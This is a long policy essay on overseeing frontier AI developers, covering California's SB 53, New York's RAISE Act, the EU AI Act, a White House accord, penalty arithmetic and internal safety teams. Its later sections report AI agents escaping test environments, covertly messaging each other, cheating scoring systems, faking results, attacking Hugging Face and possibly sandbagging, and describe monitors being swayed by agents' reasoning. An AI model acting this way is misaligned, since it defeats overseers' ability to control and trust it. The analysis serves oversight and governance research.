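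The argument against it is that the company can change its own duty by revising the framework without anyone's consent. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could relax a safeguard on the day it releases a model and explain the change a month later. It must still publish a summary of its risk assessments at release.

The law also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A developer that promises ten specific tests and runs nine has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and runs five probably has not. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. Competition may explain this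 better than fear of SB 53, but the law did nothing to prevent it.

The first public allegation of a breach, made in February 2026, concerned the wording of OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a "high" cybersecurity risk. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not applied them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

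OpenAI also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The company had written the duty, interpreted it and assessed whether it applied. A programme office that classifies its own weapon as exempt is in much the same position. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, so it remains unclear how far a company can decide its own obligations by interpreting them.

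### What California hears, and what it missed

Under SB 53, California learns about a developer's risks mostly from the developer. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The law gives no official the right to enter the company, question its staff or test a model.

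The law therefore depends on employees to report problems. It protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach to the attorney general. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protection is strong but covers only a small group. Legislators removed contractors from it before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis, although a contractor who tests models may see the same problems as an employee.

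In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it, according to KQED. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

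KQED reads that last condition as excluding OpenAI's test. A regulator could dispute this, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether its models would deceive the company. But the regulator would have to prove both deception and increased catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also reports that the hack fell outside the disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it anyway. An earlier version of the bill might have covered the hack, since the legislature later narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm.

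OpenAI has since asked California to close part of the gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security. This would be a real improvement, though it would also oblige OpenAI's competitors to pay for monitoring that OpenAI now has strong reasons to do anyway.

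The state's strongest response to the hack relied on older laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Bonta's office apparently learned the figure of 80 by investigating rather than from reports under SB 53.

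OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, a remedy SB 53 does not offer. Other states have taken a similar approach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* cites general consumer protection and privacy laws.

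Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 will also require auditors who check AI systems for compliance with California law to register and meet standards of independence. For example, an auditor may not assign someone who was responsible for the same work at the client within the past 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. But the laws do not require any developer to have an audit. Newsom then ordered officials to speed up the scheme. His order also raises the possibility of placing approved verifiers inside AI companies and developing a "kill switch", but neither is yet a legal duty.

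### New York's rule-writing office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of 27 March 2026 brought the act close to SB 53, with the same revenue threshold and a similar reliance on the company's own framework. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

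New York, unlike California, is creating an office that can write further rules. The office will sit within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could make it harder for developers to write vague frameworks, for example by specifying what a risk assessment must contain. The limits of its power will be unclear until it issues rules, and companies may challenge those rules in court. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York has not yet enforced it against anyone.

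### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties, including safety testing and incident reporting, which CGTN (2026) contrasts with the voluntary American approach. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

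These providers must evaluate their models, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A company can show compliance by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that signs the code writes its own safety framework, much as it would in California, and decides how much risk is acceptable. But it must send the framework and a report on each new model to the Commission's AI Office, whose staff can question them. The code also asks for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. This provision fits an attack like the one on Hugging Face better than SB 53 does, though it may be hard to apply to an unreleased model.

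The Commission has much stronger powers than California. It can demand documents, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of scientists can alert it to a dangerous model, so the alarm does not have to come from the company's staff. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses.

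Companies do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so this stop authority will usually apply after release. Under the Act, the Commission could fine general-purpose model providers only from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge whether the Commission will use its powers. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners, who also had wide access and strong legal powers, delayed using those powers.

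### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
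2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and oversees them.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December (CNA, 2026). By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same date. An auditor may therefore start work a month before the standards exist.

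Each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's polluting plants did, and the Accord includes none of the changes that made those auditors more honest. The auditor reports to the board committee, not to the executives whose work is under review, which should help. But directors also have a duty to the company, and the four layers do not include sending the report to the government or the public, whereas Gujarat's regulator did receive the plants' audits, although they were inaccurate.

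The Accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that hired no auditor by 31 December would break a promise to the president but not a law, though the president may well have other ways to penalise it.

Supporters of the Accord can reasonably point to its speed. The companies agreed to have auditors within about three months, while the RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after Hochul signed it. The Accord also asks companies to monitor models still in training and to have an external audit, which neither SB 53 nor California's auditor laws require. Because leading competitors signed together, each has less reason to fear that spending money on controls will put it behind. The signatories plan to meet regularly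 to set standards, and the Accord says it may make sense to turn its measures into law over time. Early experience with audits could help legislators write a better law than they would today.

The companies' own interests weaken this case. Many already have internal safety teams, so some of the Accord's promises may change little. Crowell & Moring compares the Accord with the voluntary safety commitments President Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023. The regular meetings may raise competition problems, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include many of the same measures, and Illinois has passed a law requiring safety audits.

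The promises may be easier to enforce indirectly. Bonta's suit relies partly on the claim that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were misleading. If a signatory falsely told its customers that it followed the Accord, a state attorney general could try the same argument. Someone outside the company would have to find out, and the Accord does not make that easier.

### Federal access before release

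On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the federal government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. PPC Land reports that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days. According to Fortune (2026), Trump had cancelled a signing event in May, saying that the United States led China in AI and that nothing should interfere with that lead.

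The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or approval, so a developer can formally refuse. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the forced withdrawal and OpenAI's agreement, at the government's request, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. It argues that the government now licenses models in practice.

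Export controls can stop a model that is already on sale because they define exports very broadly. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written before these events, explains that showing software to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. The Commerce Department can also tell a single company in writing that a particular action needs a licence. A developer with foreign employees and customers would find it hard to keep a controlled model running for anyone. However, the rules generally do not cover software that a company has published for everyone to download, so this power works best against companies that keep control of their models.

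The government therefore has more authority over releases in practice than its formal framework gives it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that developers cooperate because they expect resistance to be worse for them than compliance. The 19-day shutdown gave them more reason to expect this.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but objects that outsiders cannot tell how the government does it. The White House decided to keep the framework secret. It has not disclosed which abilities bring a model under review, when the 30 days begin, what happens when they end or how a company can appeal. About 100 organisations had access to restricted models in August, and the criteria for choosing them were also unpublished. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller labs objected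 to the secrecy. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials were still withholding the framework.

Some secrecy is justified. If the government published its tests, a hostile state could learn which cyber weapons American officials fear, and a developer could train a model to pass the tests. Publishing a threshold can also encourage evasion, because a company can stay just below a limit on computing power and then improve the model with methods that need less computing power.

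These are better reasons for hiding the tests than for hiding the rules. De Mooy points out that export controls on encryption long used published technical limits while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish which kinds of ability lead to a review, set a deadline after which the company may release the model, and require written reasons and legal authority for any longer delay.

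In the Gujarat experiments, the pollution regulator used its discretion to choose targets better than a lottery did, but the legal limits on pollution were public, so a plant could know that it was complying before an inspector arrived. An AI developer that does not know the limit can only try to please the officials who set it. In June the Pentagon was also fighting Anthropic in court over the limits on Claude's military use. There is no evidence that the dispute influenced the export-control action, but without published criteria an outsider has no good way to rule it out.

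### What the penalties can deter

Under the deterrence condition, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed the gain from a breach. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could release a model a month early by skipping a test it had promised in its framework, and would gain $100 million from the extra month. That is less than two days' revenue, so the assumption is fairly cautious.

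| Rule | Largest penalty for one violation | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | More than 17% |
| White House Accord | None | No chance is high enough |

Under SB 53, the company would come out $99 million ahead even if the state caught it every time, so better inspection would not make the breach unprofitable. Neither would the $10 million maximum that California's legislators considered before reducing it, or the original New York caps. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue, so it could deter a large developer. It would exceed the $100 million gain only if the developer's revenue were above about $3.3 billion. A developer with revenue of $1 billion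 would face a maximum of only about $30 million. Actual fines may also fall well below the maximum, since the Commission must take the gravity and duration of a breach into account.

The state caps apply to each violation, so the total penalty depends on how courts count violations. California would need to prove more than 100 violations of SB 53 to outweigh the gain, or more than 400 if it caught only a quarter of such breaches. The unfair competition law allows at most $2,500 per violation against each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). With two named defendants, the state would need over 20,000 violations to pass $100 million. It may be able to reach that number if a court counts every misled customer as a violation.

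The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Taking back the gain does not fully deter misconduct if some breaches go undetected. If each breach earns a company $100 million and the state catches one in four, a company that returns the full gain when caught still expects to keep $75 million per breach. To remove the incentive, the state would have to add a penalty of more than $300 million each time it catches a breach.

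Small penalties can still deter some violations. Suppose a company would save $200,000 by failing to publish a report. A $1 million penalty deters this if the chance of detection exceeds 20%, and a missing report is easy to notice. SB 53's stated purpose is mostly transparency, and its penalty caps are much better suited to that than to influencing when a company releases a model. A company can also lose customers or staff, or be sued, if its breach becomes public, and any of these could be more expensive than the fine. But these losses depend on outsiders learning of the breach, and they are hard for a regulator to control.

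A power to stop releases changes a company's incentives because a halt costs more when the model is more valuable. If each month on the market is worth $100 million, a four-month halt costs $400 million, which is enough to deter the company from skipping the test when the chance of detection exceeds 25%. A 19-day halt like Anthropic's would cost about $63 million, which would not be enough even if detection were certain. A rule that forbids release until the company shows its test results would work better than either, because skipping the test would no longer save time.

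Stopping a release also has drawbacks. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, its customers lost a supplier without warning. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) doubts that requiring safety tests before release would work at all, because the risks are so broad, models have so many uses and the technology changes so fast. Koonin also argues that rules in one country cannot constrain development elsewhere. CGTN quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who wants the government to be able to block any model that poses an unacceptable risk to national security.

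Koonin's doubts are strongest against having a regulator decide whether a model is safe, because an official could approve a dangerous model that passed every test. They are weaker against a narrower power to stop a release when the company has not run the tests in its own framework. Under SB 53, however, a company could avoid such a halt by promising fewer tests, so the regulator would also need to be able to set a minimum level of testing. New York's new office may be able to do that, but California's attorney general cannot.

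## What has been observed inside AI companies

A regulator can hold an AI company to its own safety framework, but the company's staff have to apply it day to day. The board committees planned under the White House Accord will get most of their information from internal teams and a hired auditor. The effectiveness of outside mandates therefore depends on whether a company's safety groups can restrain the teams that build, test and sell its models.

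The public record of what happens inside AI companies is thin, consisting of company disclosures, a few outside reviews, court testimony and press reports. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) a pilot. The report covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for one month. The record also leans towards conflict, because former employees often speak out after a dispute, while a safety team that quietly persuades its colleagues to delay a release leaves little for journalists to find.

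### A test in India and a promise of computing power

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review of a model before its first release. In 2023, Microsoft said the board was well ahead of any regulation requiring one and that the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

In late 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* described early signs of a Bing test there. The New Yorker published a fuller account in April 2026. According to Madhyamam's summary of that account, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher,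 later told a federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft had deployed the model before the board evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed allegations about the episode.

Microsoft's 2023 statement and Campbell's testimony can both be true, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test but before the public launch. If so, the board had formal authority over releases, but Microsoft ran Bing and could switch the model on without the board. Microsoft may also have thought a limited test was not a release. The Pentagon's weapons directive avoids this ambiguity for prototypes by counting their operational use as fielding.

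OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI closed the team that week and said it would integrate the group more deeply across its research.

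A research team cannot run large experiments without computing power, so whoever allocates it has real authority over the team's work. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power was hard to enforce because outsiders could not see how much each team used. If the 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI held on one date, and the total then doubled every year, the pledged share would fall to 5% of the total after two years without any breach of the pledge.

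In later testimony, Campbell, who left in 2024 after OpenAI also disbanded her team, said the company had become more focused on products. According to techyes, OpenAI director Zico Kolter testified that about 200 people worked on safety there, in groups responsible for guardrails, evaluations, alignment and other tasks. These accounts are compatible, since a company can employ many safety staff without letting them overrule a product team.

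OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times. In 2025 it put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that seven employees moved to other teams. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

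Specialists who work inside other teams may hear about problems sooner, but they may find it harder to object if that team's leader decides their workload or promotion. The reporting line to a head of safety reduces this problem if that person can get a decision changed.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes more about its internal risks than the law requires, and some of it is unflattering. In its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in the automated filters that guard against chemical and biological misuse, which it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other lapses, including a case of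 unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

These disclosures are to Anthropic's credit, but they also show that a company can have a safeguard and not know that it has stopped working properly, as happened with the NSA's alert list.

METR examined the report's case on misalignment, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

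Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk from such misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

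The reason for the low rating matters because abilities are improving quickly. If a model is safe mostly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, its successor may not be safe.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful outsider would probably have been too reassured. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

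Anthropic redacted much more of METR's next study, in which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

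That concern is reasonable, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was measuring. But it does not explain every difference between what Anthropic told METR and what it told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

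Small differences can matter when a model is near a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets this threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

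Outside review can change what a company writes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. It is unclear whether the criticism also changed how Anthropic's research teams worked.

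METR takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies, which makes it more independent than Gujarat's auditors were. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for free. In Tirole's model of collusion, a favour such as continued access could make an inspector lenient. METR's published criticism suggests that its reliance on access has not silenced it, although nobody can see what it might have written if access were guaranteed. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that such access still depends on company policy. Another outside review found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then widened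 that coverage.

### Tests that reached outside systems

An OpenAI hacking test led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test so that it could measure their underlying abilities, and it relied on a closed environment to contain the models. The staff running the test presumably set those limits. They had a good reason to remove safeguards that would distort the result, but that also gave them a reason to be optimistic about the containment.

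Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 eventually took part in activity against Hugging Face. The agents were originally trying to cheat a test's scoring system. They had been leaving each other notes since May, and by late May some had found a way onto the internet. In early July OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and rebuilt it, but on 8 July agents began using it to communicate again.

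Someone at OpenAI had therefore noticed a problem with the service before the attack, but testing continued. That person may not have known that agents had caused the problem. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that for two months nobody realised what the agents were doing. A safety board cannot stop a test over a danger that the people running the test have not recognised.

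OpenAI disclosed the incident in July and invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. They had six days in OpenAI's offices, and the company limited their investigation to the week of the attack. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months, but in less depth. California's law apparently did not require the company to report the incident. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who wants mandatory reporting, complained that Congress could not know whether the incident was unprecedented while disclosure remained voluntary.

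The Hugging Face incident was not the only case of agents evading controls. METR had already documented 44 incidents across the four companies in its pilot, including escapes from test environments and faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic and Meta also reported smaller incidents. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later backed away from this explanation, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. The first explanation Congress received therefore came from Anthropic, which had the most reason to prefer a harmless one.

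Both companies then tightened their testing. OpenAI introduced faster monitoring and required engineers to use stricter guardrails. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in October over safety concerns. Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Amodei says that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but delayed their general release until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards, and that the delay probably lost it much of its lead.

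These decisions are good evidence that companies can restrain their own teams, even when it costs them sales. They are weaker evidence that an internal safety group can do so against the leadership's wishes, because the group's influence isn't really tested when executives already want to delay a model.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring.

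According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni understood OpenAI to be implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers said in a letter that they had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, specifically in Balesni's work with other companies.

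OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also promised to embed outside assessors in the company, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

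Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to enforce confidentiality, and if it cannot trust its staff with secrets, it will probably show less to reviewers. But if Korbak's account is accurate, an employee could do assigned work with an outside reviewer and be fired without learning which rule he had broken. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most outside commentators believed the researchers, though few of them can have seen the evidence.

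The dismissals matter for alarm oversight whichever side is right, because other employees will respond to what they think happened. Suppose 20 people know about a problem and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 88%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 2%, that figure falls to 33%. If secrecy means that only three people know, the chance is 27% without that fear and 6% with it.

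California protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, but that protection may not cover conversations with METR, which is a private nonprofit. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's directors and to internal bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group. Those bodies could partly reassure employees by examining the evidence themselves, even if they kept it confidential.

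David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with major launches, resigned at about the same time. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and that rules would not fix this without a change of culture. This is one person's judgment, but few people were better placed to compare what OpenAI knew with what it published.

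### AI agents as a layer below the human team

The human team used to be the lowest layer in this chain, but it now delegates much of its work to AI agents. According to a figure quoted by a critic of Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, and Amodei's reply treated this as ordinary business. In Williamson's model of hierarchies, if each layer passes on 90% of an instruction, adding a sixth layer reduces the share that arrives from 59% to 53%. Applying this to AI agents assumes that they lose no more of the instruction than people do.

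Agents can also add their own layers of delegation. Shivam reports that on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack, one agent made about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and the agents that received them often delegated further. In a sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received work that traced back to the same agent. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, so its staff were nominally in charge of a hierarchy they did not know existed.

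An agent could also deliberately do its assigned work badly without disclosing it, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic considers this danger in its August report and argues that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from it. If an agent refused to do a piece of safety research it objected to, the researchers would at least know that they needed another way to do the work. If it did the research poorly instead, they might only conclude that the problem was hard. Sandbagging could mislead an outside overseer too. If agents help build the tests that a safety report relies on, poor work may leave dangers undiscovered, and the staff who sign the report may honestly believe it.

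A company could look for such behaviour by giving an agent equally hard tasks under different descriptions. If, for example, the agent completed 30% of tasks described as product work but only 20% of those described as safety research, the company would need about 290 tasks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A team is unlikely to notice a gap that size in everyday work.

Companies and reviewers also use AI to check AI, but this does not necessarily solve the problem. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. METR used models similar to those involved in the Hugging Face attack to analyse the agents' actions, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the analysis. Human reviewers can be misled too, but an AI reviewer built on a similar model may share the blind spots of the model it is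 checking.

Adding agents does not necessarily improve checking either, because each may leave it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people do it, and AI agents might do the same. Suppose an agent working alone would check a result 90% of the time, but each agent in a team of five would check it only 30% of the time, independently of the others. At least one of the five would then check it about 83% of the time, which is less often than the agent working alone.

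Naming an agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. The Federal Reserve is trying a similar remedy with people by putting one leader in charge of each supervisory region, after committees let its bank examiners put off decisions. A company could give every team of agents a safety lead fairly cheaply, but a person would still have to check that the lead does its job.

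## Proposed designs, tested against the evidence

AI companies can restrain their own teams, but they can also change their minds, so several researchers and campaigners have proposed stronger outside oversight. The experiments and case histories suggest four tests for any such design:

1. The overseer can get information without asking the unit for it. The surveillance court relied on the NSA's own reports and had a false picture for almost three years.
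2. Someone other than the unit appoints and pays the overseer. Gujarat's auditors reported far more honestly under a reform that included this change.
3. The overseer can stop the work, or at least restrict it.
4. The unit keeps the discretion it needs. Officials in Punjab bought supplies more cheaply when they had more freedom.

Three recent proposals concern AI companies, and two concern the government's own use of AI.

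### Supervisors with access to the company

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that governments supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. A law would forbid a company from using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model unless it accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff at any level. At first they would mostly learn, and pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

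*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on this work, describes what supervisors might examine, including logs of what models produce, records of their reasoning, and versions of the models without safeguards. Some of this could arrive automatically, as reports of American securities trades already do. The essay acknowledges that supervisors could never read everything and would depend partly on summaries the company prepares. The design therefore passes the first test only for the data that arrives automatically.

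Wills accepts that supervisors may grow too deferential to the industry, especially when it can offer them much higher salaries. The essay quotes several remedies from Wills's longer paper. Supervisors would move to a different company at least every five years and wait several years before working for one they had supervised. They would also examine the same issue at several companies at once, and several agencies would share the work.

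These remedies have drawbacks. Gujarat's inspectors chose their targets well partly because they had visited the same plants for years, and rotation loses some of that knowledge. Sharing the work among agencies could cause delays like those at Silicon Valley Bank. A long wait before staff can join a company makes it harder to recruit experts, who would give up several years of industry pay.

Oversight would at least need few experts. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banks, according to the essay. Similar teams for the three to six leading American AI companies would need between 45 and 120 people, and fees from the companies could pay for them. Wills thinks that governments can attract such people by offering public service and real decisions to make. This is plausible for a few dozen recruits, though no government has tried it on this scale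 while competing with current AI salaries.

Supervisors with access to company secrets would also be targets for spies. The essay proposes that they inspect a model's internal workings at the company's offices, so that no copy leaves the building. This would reduce the risk of theft, but supervisors would still carry sensitive knowledge in their heads and notes.

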